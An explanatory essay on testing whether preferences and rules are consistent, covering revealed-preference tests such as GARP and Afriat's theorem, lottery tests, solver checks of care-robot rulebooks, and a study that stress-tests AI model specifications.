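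The diner might also have chosen mushrooms on Wednesday because they wrongly thought the kitchen had only raw onions left. We can test this by telling them the truth and seeing whether they choose differently.

These checks assume that the diner understands the questions and is trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the agent's biases. Even if we know exactly what someone would do in every possible situation, we can pair any values with a planner that leads to that behaviour, if only because a planner could produce the same behaviour regardless of the values.

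The diner might rank onions first, pineapple second and mushrooms last, and have made a mistake on Wednesday. They might have the opposite ranking and have made mistakes on Monday and Tuesday. Or their choices might reflect their preferences perfectly, in which case the preferences form a cycle. We can't tell which explanation is right from further choices, because we can explain those in the same three ways.

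A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner, and they show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
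- The person values *not* doing what they do, and always takes the action they value least.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which their values are exactly reversed and they plan to get what they value least. These results require a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language to make any given explanation short.

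Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Broome similarly argues that we can't test for consistency until we have decided which differences are worth caring about.

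In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) show how much we can infer once we make such assumptions. They assume that an agent may have false beliefs, choose partly at random and discount later rewards hyperbolically, as in the example of the $10 and the $15. For each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, their program calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be, and uses this to calculate how probable the combination is.

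In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The paper's program, which infers preferences from behaviour, concludes either that she chooses largely at random or that she preferred the cafe and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she did foresee it. But if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The program keeps both explanations when it can't tell which is right.

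In another example, the agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the agent prefers doughnuts and the visit to the cafe is random. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, and a higher one if we assume at the start that very random behaviour is unlikely. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's, the people also rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

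This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program can detect only the kinds of error that its designers included. They left out the possibility that Alice hates doughnuts and always plans to get what she hates. That was sensible, but Alice's behaviour didn't rule it out. If people make a kind of error that the designers didn't think of, the program may misclassify it as a preference.

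### No preference at all

Someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with their wedding album may make choices that form a cycle if forced to choose. Tversky's participants also had to choose one gamble every time. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise this method because people may well have no preference between gambles that are hard to compare. The researchers recommend letting people say so. If the owner of the egg can answer "no preference", two of the three choices in the cycle disappear.

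But "no preference" could mean that the egg and the album are tied or that they are unranked. The small-improvement test can help to tell these apart:

1. Ask whether the owner prefers the egg or the album. Suppose they have no preference.
2. Find a small improvement that they clearly want. Suppose they prefer the egg and $10 to the egg alone.
3. Ask whether they prefer the egg and $10 to the album.

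If the egg and the album were tied, the owner would have to answer yes in step 3, just as someone who likes pistachio and mint equally would have to prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio. If the owner still has no preference, the two were not tied.

The test can go wrong if people can't notice small differences. Someone may taste the difference between two and three spoonfuls of sugar in their coffee, but be unable to tell either from two and a half. If they like sweet coffee, they will prefer three spoonfuls to two but have no preference between either and two and a half. Their answers look like those of the egg's owner, but the cause is a limited sense of taste, whereas the egg's owner would almost certainly notice $10 and has difficulty comparing two kinds of value.

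The owner may instead have a ranking but not know it yet, which is harder to rule out. They may value the album slightly more than the egg and $10 without realising it. More time or information might then lead them to a definite answer, whereas if the options are really unranked, they may still have no preference after learning everything relevant.

A cycle in someone's choices is much harder to explain as a missing preference if they could have answered "no preference" and didn't. It is harder still if they would pay a little for each exchange, as the victim of a money pump does.

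## How can choices and comparisons be tested for a utility function?

Spotting a cycle among three pizza toppings is easy, but it is much harder with hundreds of comparisons, or when the options are lotteries or baskets of shopping. Economists and mathematicians have found exact tests for these cases. Each test can produce either a utility function that fits the data or a certificate, a short list of the agent's own judgements that together prove that no utility function fits. Anyone who doubts a negative result can check the certificate by hand.

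The tests treat every judgement as a real preference, so we have to rule out slips and changes of mind separately.

### Rankings

Draw each option as a point, and draw an arrow from A to B whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B. If there are finitely many options, a utility function fits these preferences exactly when no path of arrows returns to its start. A path that returns to its start rules out a utility function, because utility has to fall with every step. If there is no such path, the following method finds a utility function:

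1. Find an option that no arrow points to. Remove it, along with the arrows that leave it.
2. Repeat this until no options are left, or until every remaining option has an arrow pointing to it.
3. If no options are left, number them in the order of removal, with the highest utility for the first one removed.
4. If some options are left, start at any of them and follow the arrows backwards. There is always another arrow to follow, and there are only finitely many options, so the path must eventually reach an option for the second time. That part of the path is a cycle, and its arrows are the certificate.

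Suppose a diner prefers anchovies to onions, onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, mushrooms to onions, and mushrooms to olives. No arrow points to anchovies, so we remove them. Each of the other four toppings still has an arrow pointing to it. Going backwards from olives, we reach mushrooms, pineapple, onions and mushrooms again. The certificate is therefore the three judgements about onions, pineapple and mushrooms, and the other two judgements are irrelevant. Without the preference for mushrooms over onions, the method would remove anchovies, onions, pineapple, mushrooms and olives in that order, and the utilities 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would fit.

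The test's running time grows at most in proportion to n², where n is the number of options, so doubling n makes it take up to about four times as long.

The same test works when someone chooses from a longer menu. We draw an arrow from the chosen option to every other option on the menu. Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, proves that if each choice reflects a strict preference, a utility function rationalises the choices exactly when the arrows form no cycle. The menus can even come from an infinite set of options. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, points out that the agent has chosen only finitely many of them, so we can assign utilities to those and give everything else a lower utility.

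Ties change the test slightly. We draw a tie as two weak arrows, one in each direction, meaning "at least as good". Only a cycle with at least one strict arrow is a contradiction. Suppose a diner finds onions and pineapple equally good, finds pineapple and peppers equally good, and strictly prefers onions to peppers. These preferences are contradictory because a strict arrow runs from onions to peppers, and weak arrows lead from peppers back through pineapple to onions.

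To find such cycles quickly, we can sort the options into groups, placing two options in the same group if some path of arrows leads from each to the other. All the options in a group must have the same utility, so the preferences fail the test exactly when a strict arrow joins two members of the same group. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference* (Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma) shows that this method also takes time proportional to n².

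### Purchases

Shoppers' purchases show part of how they rank baskets of goods, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from them. If a shopper buys one basket when another costs no more, they reveal a preference for the basket they bought. If the other basket costs less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought it and spent the change on a little more of something.

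The last step assumes that the shopper would always like a little more of something. Without that assumption, indifference between all baskets would explain any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the condition that no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. This is the rule for rankings with ties, applied to baskets. The following purchases violate it:

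| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Purchase | Amount spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 a kilo | $2 a kilo | 1 kilo of rice, 2 of beans | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 a kilo | $1 a kilo | 2 kilos of rice, 1 of beans | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper bought more of whichever food was more expensive. In week 1 they could have bought the other basket and kept a dollar, so they revealed a strict preference for the basket with more beans. In week 2 they revealed the opposite preference. The two purchases form a cycle, which is the certificate that no utility function fits both preferences.

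Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only condition we need to check. According to Afriat's theorem, the following statements are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function rationalises them, and for every basket there is a slightly different one that it ranks higher.
- Some continuous, concave utility function that always ranks more above less rationalises them. (Concave roughly means that each extra kilo adds no more than the one before.)
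- For each purchase t there is a number u(t) and a positive number λ(t) such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

These are called the Afriat inequalities. We can think of u(t) as the utility of basket t and λ(t) as the utility of one more dollar when the shopper bought it. If basket s would have cost three dollars more than the shopper spent on basket t, its utility can exceed u(t) by at most 3λ(t). If it would have cost one dollar less, its utility must be at least λ(t) below u(t).

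For the rice and beans, each basket cost a dollar less than the shopper spent, so the inequalities are:

1. u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1)
2. u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2)

Adding them gives λ(1) + λ(2) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

If the shopper had bought the baskets in the opposite weeks, each would have cost $4 and the alternative $5. The inequalities would become u(2) ≤ u(1) + λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) + λ(2), which hold if both utilities are 4 and both values of λ are 1. Afriat also showed how to turn these numbers into a utility function for every possible basket. For each purchase t, we subtract what the shopper spent from what the basket would have cost that week, multiply the difference by λ(t), and add u(t). The basket's utility is the smallest of the results. Here, the utility of a basket with r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b. Both purchases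 have a utility of 4, and nothing the shopper could have bought for $4 in either week has a higher one.

Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, call the theorem remarkable partly because it shows that if any ordinary utility function rationalises a finite list of purchases, then so does one that is continuous and concave and always ranks more above less. No finite list of purchases at fixed prices could therefore refute those extra assumptions without also ruling out every ordinary utility function.

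The test can go wrong if the shop sells only whole units. If rice and beans came only in one-kilo bags and the shopper had no use for a spare dollar, the shopper might have been indifferent between the two baskets. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Matthew Polisson and John Quah that removes this problem if the shopper can also spend money on at least one good sold in any quantity, even if we don't observe that spending.

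There are usually too many possible cycles to check one at a time. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculate that 26 purchases have about 4 × 10²⁵. The grouping method for ties avoids checking each cycle. It treats each purchase as a point and takes time proportional to n² for n purchases. Talla Nobibon and colleagues prove that no method can run faster than in time proportional to n log n.

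### How bad is a violation?

A single careless purchase can make a shopper fail GARP. Dean writes that real data almost always violate it, and that classifying everyone as irrational would not be very interesting. Economists have therefore invented indices that measure how far a list of purchases is from satisfying GARP.

*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how much waste we would have to tolerate to treat the purchases as consistent. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count a revealed preference only if the other basket cost at most e times what the shopper spent, and we call it strict if the basket cost less than that. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and the index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP (or the limit, if there is no highest value). In the rice and beans example, the shopper spent $5 each week and the other basket cost $4. If e is above 0.8, 5e is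 more than 4, so both preferences remain strict and GARP fails. At exactly 0.8, both become weak and GARP holds, so the index is 0.8. A common interpretation is that the shopper wasted up to a fifth of their money.

The *money-pump index* measures how much a trader could make from the cycle, as a share of what the shopper spent. The trader buys the week 1 basket at week 2 prices for $4 and sells it to the shopper in week 1 for $5. They also buy the week 2 basket at week 1 prices for $4 and sell it to the shopper in week 2 for $5. The trader is imaginary, so it doesn't matter that nobody can shop at next week's prices. The profit is $2 and the shopper spent $10, so the index is 0.2. When there are several cycles, Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median of their indices.

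The *Houtman-Maks index* is the size of the largest set of purchases that satisfies GARP. Here it is one out of two, because each purchase satisfies GARP on its own but the two together do not.

Dean's notes contain a useful comparison. Two shoppers each have $10. Both goods cost $2 at first, and later one costs $3 and the other $1. Alba buys one unit of the first good and four of the second, and Bruno buys two and three. After the prices change, both buy three and one. (The names are added here.) The indices work out as follows:

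| Shopper | Afriat's index | Money-pump index | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and beans | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1 of 2 |
| Alba | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |
| Bruno | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 of 2 |

At the later prices, Alba's first basket would have cost $7 and Bruno's $9, so Alba's violation is more costly. The Houtman-Maks index doesn't reflect this difference because it only counts purchases. Afriat's index doesn't separate Alba from the shopper who bought rice and beans, because it depends only on the revealed preference that is easiest to remove, whereas the money-pump index adds up the losses around the whole cycle.

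The difference can be large in longer cycles. Dean describes three purchases in which the shopper could have saved $1, $1 and $10 by buying the next basket in the cycle. The trader would make $12, so if each purchase cost $20 and there are no other cycles, the money-pump index is 12/60, or 0.2. But removing either of the $1 preferences breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is 0.95, which suggests only a small mistake.

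It might seem that a better index could avoid all these problems. Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index can have two properties that we would naturally want. An accurate index gives a perfect score only to purchases that satisfy GARP, and a continuous index never jumps when the purchases change by a tiny amount. Their example has two purchases of $12 each:

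- At prices of $2 and $1, the shopper buys four units of each good. The other basket would have cost $9.
- At prices of $1 and $2, the shopper buys two units of the first good and five of the second. The other basket would have cost exactly $12.

These purchases violate GARP. But if the first basket had contained very slightly less of the first good and slightly more of the second, it would have cost just over $12 at the later prices, so the shopper couldn't have afforded it then and there would be no violation. An accurate index must therefore be discontinuous, as the Houtman-Maks index is. Afriat's index is continuous, but it gives these purchases a perfect score of 1 although they fail the test. This is a minor fault if we only want to know how serious a violation is, since a tiny change in the purchases would remove this one.

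The indices also differ in how long they take to compute. A computer can find Afriat's index quickly by testing GARP at different values of e and narrowing down the range. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, the average money-pump index is NP-hard to compute, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, though the largest and smallest values over all cycles are easy to compute. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that, unless P = NP, no fast method can even approximate the Houtman-Maks index to within a guaranteed fixed factor. Dean reports that standard software can still often compute it for data of moderate size.

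### Lotteries

Two judgements about lotteries can contradict each other without forming a cycle. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In a common version, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
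| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose A, because they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had a certain million. They also choose D, because 10% and 11% seem about the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million. These choices give only two arrows, from A to B and from D to C, so there is no cycle. If we treat the lotteries as four unrelated options, we can easily find utilities that fit.

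However, a lottery's expected utility depends on the utilities of its prizes. The test for lotteries therefore looks for numbers for the prizes. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. To turn the judgement "p over q" into an inequality, we subtract the chance of each prize under q from its chance under p, multiply by the prize's utility, and require the total to be above zero:

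1. A over B: −0.01u(0) + 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) > 0
2. D over C: 0.01u(0) − 0.11u(1) + 0.10u(5) > 0

When we add these inequalities, everything on the left cancels, leaving 0 > 0. So no utilities for the prizes can satisfy both judgements, however much the person fears ending up with nothing.

The mathematician Paul Gordan proved a theorem in the nineteenth century that turns this into a general test. For any finite list of such inequalities, exactly one of the following is true:

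- Some utilities satisfy all of them.
- There are weights, none of them negative and not all zero, that make the differences p − q add up to zero for every prize.

Utilities that fit and such weights can't both exist, because multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results would give 0 > 0. When no utilities fit, the weights always exist. We can picture each difference p − q as a rope tied to a ring. Utilities that fit would give us a direction in which every rope pulls the ring at least slightly. If there is no such direction, people could pull on some of the ropes with the right strengths to keep the ring still, and those strengths are the weights. Peter Fishburn developed this test for expected utility in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975).

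The weights and the judgements they belong to are the certificate. In Allais's example both weights are 1, but they can differ. Suppose a traveller prefers a certain trip to Bangkok to a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam. They also prefer a 25% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. The inequalities are:

1. u(Bangkok) − 0.5u(Cardiff) − 0.5u(Amsterdam) > 0
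2. −0.5u(Bangkok) + 0.25u(Cardiff) + 0.25u(Amsterdam) > 0

If we count the second inequality twice and add the first, everything cancels. The weights are 1 and 2.

A cycle is a special case of this. An outcome that is certain is a lottery with a 100% chance of one prize, so the preference for onions over pineapple becomes u(onions) − u(pineapple) > 0. Giving each preference in a cycle a weight of 1 makes everything cancel. Border uses Gordan's theorem to prove the converse. If the weights make everything cancel and "onions over pineapple" has a positive weight, some other judgement must cancel the −u(pineapple), so it must rank pineapple above something else. The same is true of that option, and so on. With finitely many options, the chain must eventually repeat one, which completes a cycle.

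If the list also contains judgements that one lottery is at least as good as another, a related theorem by Theodore Motzkin applies. The certificate must then include at least one strict judgement, just as a contradictory cycle must.

A computer can solve the inequalities by linear programming, a standard method. The software usually can't handle "greater than 0", so we ask for "at least 1" instead. This doesn't change the result, because we can multiply all the utilities by a large enough number. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) note in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that the test runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. If someone has ranked n lotteries from best to worst, n − 1 inequalities are enough, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking (*Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility*, 2021). A theorem by Lim and Strzalecki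 implies that a certificate never needs more judgements than there are prizes, so with three prizes, three judgements are always enough.

Checking choices directly against the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can miss contradictions. Lim and Strzalecki show that a program that did this would find nothing wrong with Allais's choices of A over B and D over C. All four lotteries combine an 11% chance of something with an 89% chance of something else. In A and C, the 11% part is a certain $1 million. In B and D, it is a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The other 89% is $1 million in A and B, and nothing in C and D. By independence, someone who prefers the certain million to the gamble must choose A and C, and someone who prefers the gamble must choose B and D. Because nobody asked these people to compare the certain million with the gamble, their observed choices don't violate independence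 directly, even though no answer to that question would be consistent with both choices. The inequalities take the missing comparison into account automatically.

Lim and Strzalecki also consider data that show only what percentage of people chose each lottery. For each outcome, A's probability minus B's equals C's minus D's, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. If everyone maximises expected utility and no one is indifferent between the lotteries in either pair, the percentage who choose A over B must equal the percentage who choose C over D, even if people's utilities are very different.

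Random errors can make such comparisons misleading. In a common model, people make more errors when two expected utilities are closer. The expected utilities in the traveller's second choice are half as far apart as in the first, so people would make more errors there, and the percentages could differ even if everyone maximised expected utility. In Allais's example, the gap is the same in both choices, so these errors would affect both equally. Lim and Strzalecki design an experiment in which such errors cannot produce a violation.

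### Could anyone have failed?

A test of consistency needs power, which means that someone who chose at random would probably fail it. Passing a test that nobody could fail doesn't show much. In Dean's extreme example, someone chooses once from each of two menus that have no options in common, so nobody could fail because no choices could form a cycle.

For purchases, the usual measure of power, from the economist Stephen Bronars, is the probability that a shopper who spends the whole budget at random would violate GARP. In the rice and beans example, suppose the shopper has $5 each week and every way of spending it is equally likely. In week 1 they could buy anything from 0 to 5 kilos of rice. They could afford their week 1 basket in week 2 only if it contains at most 5/3 kilos of rice, which has a 1/3 chance. By the same reasoning, there is a 1/3 chance that they could have afforded their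 week 2 basket in week 1. They violate GARP only if both happen, so the power is 1/9.

Most random shoppers would therefore pass. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called predictive success, which accounts for this by subtracting the pass rate of random shoppers from that of real ones. If 90% of real shoppers passed our two-week test, its predictive success would be only about 0.01, because 89% of random shoppers would pass too.

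Tests with more comparisons are usually better at detecting random choices. Someone who chose at random between every pair of three toppings would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With five toppings there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of choice, of which 120 fit a ranking, so the test would detect random choices about 88% of the time. For purchases, it also matters how prices and budgets change. If a shopper's budget grows so much that they could never have afforded the later baskets on their earlier budgets, their choices can't violate GARP. Echenique and colleagues used supermarket records partly because supermarket prices change often compared with how much people spend.

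Random choice isn't a very demanding comparison, and Dean mentions that researchers can use more realistic models of error instead. A test with high power against random choice may still miss a person who makes one particular kind of mistake.

Experiments with lotteries can have no power to detect violations of expected utility. Some researchers draw the lotteries at random to avoid favouring any theory. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes come from a continuous range, expected utility will almost certainly fit the answers, whatever they are. Suppose one question offers prizes of $23.17 and $8.40, and another offers $41.06 and $12.95. Each prize appears only once, so we can choose utilities that fit one answer without affecting the other. Allais's questions have power because the same three prizes appear in both.

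Real experiments round their prizes, so a violation is possible in principle. But Lim and Strzalecki calculate that none of the 4,741 people they considered in choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, could have failed the test. This held even when they counted each person's more frequent answer to a repeated question as that person's choice. If we also assume that more money is always better, 2,035 of these people faced questions that could reveal a violation.

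### What does a pass show?

If an agent passes a test with good power, at least one utility function fits the data, and usually many others do too. For the shopper who passed by buying more of the cheaper food each week, we gave both baskets a utility of 4, but the Afriat inequalities would still hold if we raised either one to 5. Fostel and colleagues prove that *any* ranking of the baskets can fit when each basket would have cost more in every other week than the shopper spent that week. They warn against reading too much into the particular function the method produces.

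The function can also rank options that the agent would leave unranked. If a person has never compared the Fabergé egg with the wedding album, there is no arrow between them, and the ranking test passes. The method still gives each a number, and one number may be higher only because we happened to remove that option first.

An agent can also satisfy GARP without trying to maximise anything. A shopper who splits their money equally between rice and beans every week, out of habit, will never violate GARP, because these purchases maximise the amount of rice multiplied by the amount of beans within their budget. That function predicts the shopper's behaviour well for as long as the habit lasts, but we can't conclude that they have ever thought about which basket they like best.

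Passing the test shows only that the choices seen so far are consistent. Suppose the shopper who passed goes back in week 3, when rice costs $3 a kilo and beans cost $1, and spends $9 on three kilos of rice. Their week 1 basket, two kilos of rice and one of beans, would have cost only $7. But in week 1 they spent $4 on that basket when three kilos of rice would have cost $3. They chose each basket when the other was cheaper, so the three weeks together violate GARP even though the first two satisfied it.

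## How can written rules and general principles be checked?

To test preferences, we start from comparisons or choices people have already made. Rules and principles are harder to check because they also apply to situations nobody has considered. One useful tool is a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false statements and looks for a way to make it true. Given "p or q, and not p", it finds that p must be false and q true. Given "p, and not p", it reports that the formula can't be true.

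### A robot with two rules

Suppose a care robot has two rules:

1. Do not speak while the patient is asleep.
2. If an alarm goes off, announce it aloud at once.

If S stands for "the patient is asleep", A for "an alarm is going off" and T for "the robot is talking", the rules become the formulas S → ¬T and A → T, where → means "if … then". The solver finds that they are satisfiable. For example, if the patient is awake and there is no alarm, both formulas are true whether or not the robot is talking.

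But the robot still has a problem in one of the four possible situations:

| Situation | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Awake, no alarm | Talking or silence |
| Asleep, no alarm | Silence |
| Awake, alarm | Talking |
| Asleep, alarm | Nothing |

The solver didn't find this quandary because it could set S and A as well as T, whereas the robot controls only T. Together, the two formulas imply that no alarm goes off while the patient is asleep, and the robot can't make that true by following its rules.

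So the first result shows that the code is consistent in roughly Marcus's sense, which requires only one possible world where everyone complies. The author needs to know whether the robot has a permitted action in *every* situation that can arise. To check the last situation in the table, we add S and A to the two rules and run the solver again. This time it finds the formulas unsatisfiable.

Situations that can't arise don't matter. If the alarm always wakes the patient, the robot will never face the last row, but we have to add the formula A → ¬S for the solver to take this into account. Payette explains that Hamblin pictured the possible courses of events as a branching tree, with a code forbidding some of the steps. To check for a quandary, we then look for any path that leads to a point where the code forbids every next step.

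Listing every situation soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations. We can instead use the solver to search for a situation in which the rules that apply can't all be followed.

When a code has hundreds of rules, it helps to know which ones conflict. Many solvers can also produce a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of formulas that cannot all be true but could be if any one of them were removed. For the robot, it consists of S, A and the two rules. This subset is a certificate for a rulebook. To remove the conflict, the author has to change at least one of these two rules or prevent the situation, and changing other rules won't help, but the subset doesn't show which of the two to change.

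*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses such subsets to check the explanations of decisions about who is eligible for a public programme. If an explanation conflicts with the law, the software identifies the legal provisions involved. The decision itself may still be correct.

A minimal subset can contain more than two rules. Suppose the author changes rule 2 so that the robot may announce an alarm by talking or by flashing the lights, and another rule forbids flashing lights near patients with epilepsy. If an alarm goes off while a patient with epilepsy is asleep, the robot can obey any two of the three rules but not all three, so comparing the rules in pairs would miss the conflict.

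### Rules with deadlines and exceptions

Rules for real machines are more complicated. Several research groups use a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) rules. A typical rule has the form "when this happens, do that within ten minutes, unless …".

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. Suppose the robot finds someone on the floor who refuses the call, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot can't follow both rules,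 because the first requires a call within two minutes and the second forbids one for another three.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot would always have time to call after a smoke alarm. This also weakens the protection for people who refuse help, because after one minute no rule stops the robot from calling, even if there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have changed the ban less.

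The same rules also required the wrong thing in some cases, a fault that even a consistent code can have. An unconscious person can't agree to anything, so the ban also applied to the people who needed help most urgently. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs some way to tell whether someone is responsive.

Deadlines also make conflicts harder to spot. In an artificial example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), a robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the call and the request come at the same time, the robot can open the curtains during the last ten minutes. If the request comes ten minutes after the call, the ban covers all the remaining time. The description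 of a situation therefore has to include what has already happened.

Feng and colleagues built a checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, which translates rules into an extended form of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". It distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A conflict is *vacuous* if triggering a certain rule always means breaking some rule, and *situational* if this happens only in some circumstances, as with the care robot.

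The researchers tried the checker on nine projects, including a robot that helps people dress, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for them and reviewed the rules by hand. The checker took less than a minute per project and found:

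- no vacuous conflicts
- 20 situational conflicts, each involving two or three rules
- 8 redundant rules
- 2 cases in which the rules prevented the system from doing its job
- 38 kinds of undesirable behaviour that the rules failed to prevent.

Feng and colleagues think the manual review probably explains why there were no vacuous conflicts, but the same review missed all 20 situational conflicts. Each of these depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 facts the system could observe, so a reader would have had to imagine the right circumstances to notice the conflict. Eight were in the driver-monitoring system, and three of the other projects had none.

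These numbers come from the rule-writers, who were co-authors of the paper but worked separately from those who built the checker. The rules may also contain more than 20 conflicts, because the checker looks for cases where one rule directly blocks what another requires, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some situational conflicts don't take this form.

Later work applies the checker to other systems and tries to make its results easier to use. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a conflict in a system that monitors patients' vital signs outdoors. If a patient restricts their consent while the system is tracking them, it must either violate the new consent or fail to monitor the patient. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends fixing vacuous conflicts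 before situational ones, because every situation that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule is also a situational conflict.

The people who write these rules often have no technical training. Early versions of LEGOS-SLEEC illustrated each conflict with a list of everything the system could observe, most of which was irrelevant. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues removed more than 80% of these details from the reports of situational conflicts. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with the new version, though its auto-completion feature also saved them time. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) instead uses a language model to explain the results of an older checker.

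### Specifications written in prose

AI companies describe how their models should behave in long documents, often called model specifications. These documents are in ordinary English, so a solver can't check them directly. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by asking models questions in which two values conflict and examining their answers.

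The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which the two values conflict, along with two versions in which the user clearly favours one of them. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

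Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

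The researchers asked three language models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. They counted an answer as failing if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five answers failed for 0.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed least, and for 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most.

If models give five very different answers that all break the specification, perhaps no answer would satisfy it. Five similar answers would be weaker evidence, since they could all fail because the models share a bad habit. Even five very different failures don't rule out a sixth answer that complies, whereas a solver's result covers every possible answer.

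Zhang and colleagues examined some of the failures and described several as contradictions. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous help. If a request has legitimate research uses but carries some risk, refusing seems to break the first principle and helping seems to break the second. This may be closer to a gap than a contradiction, because adding a limit on acceptable risk to the document could resolve it.

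The judges also disagreed with each other. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge found the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, and another found it non-compliant because it left out well-established science. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the figure for the requests with the most disagreement rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The link between disagreement and failure seems well supported, but the number of contradictions in the document is very uncertain.

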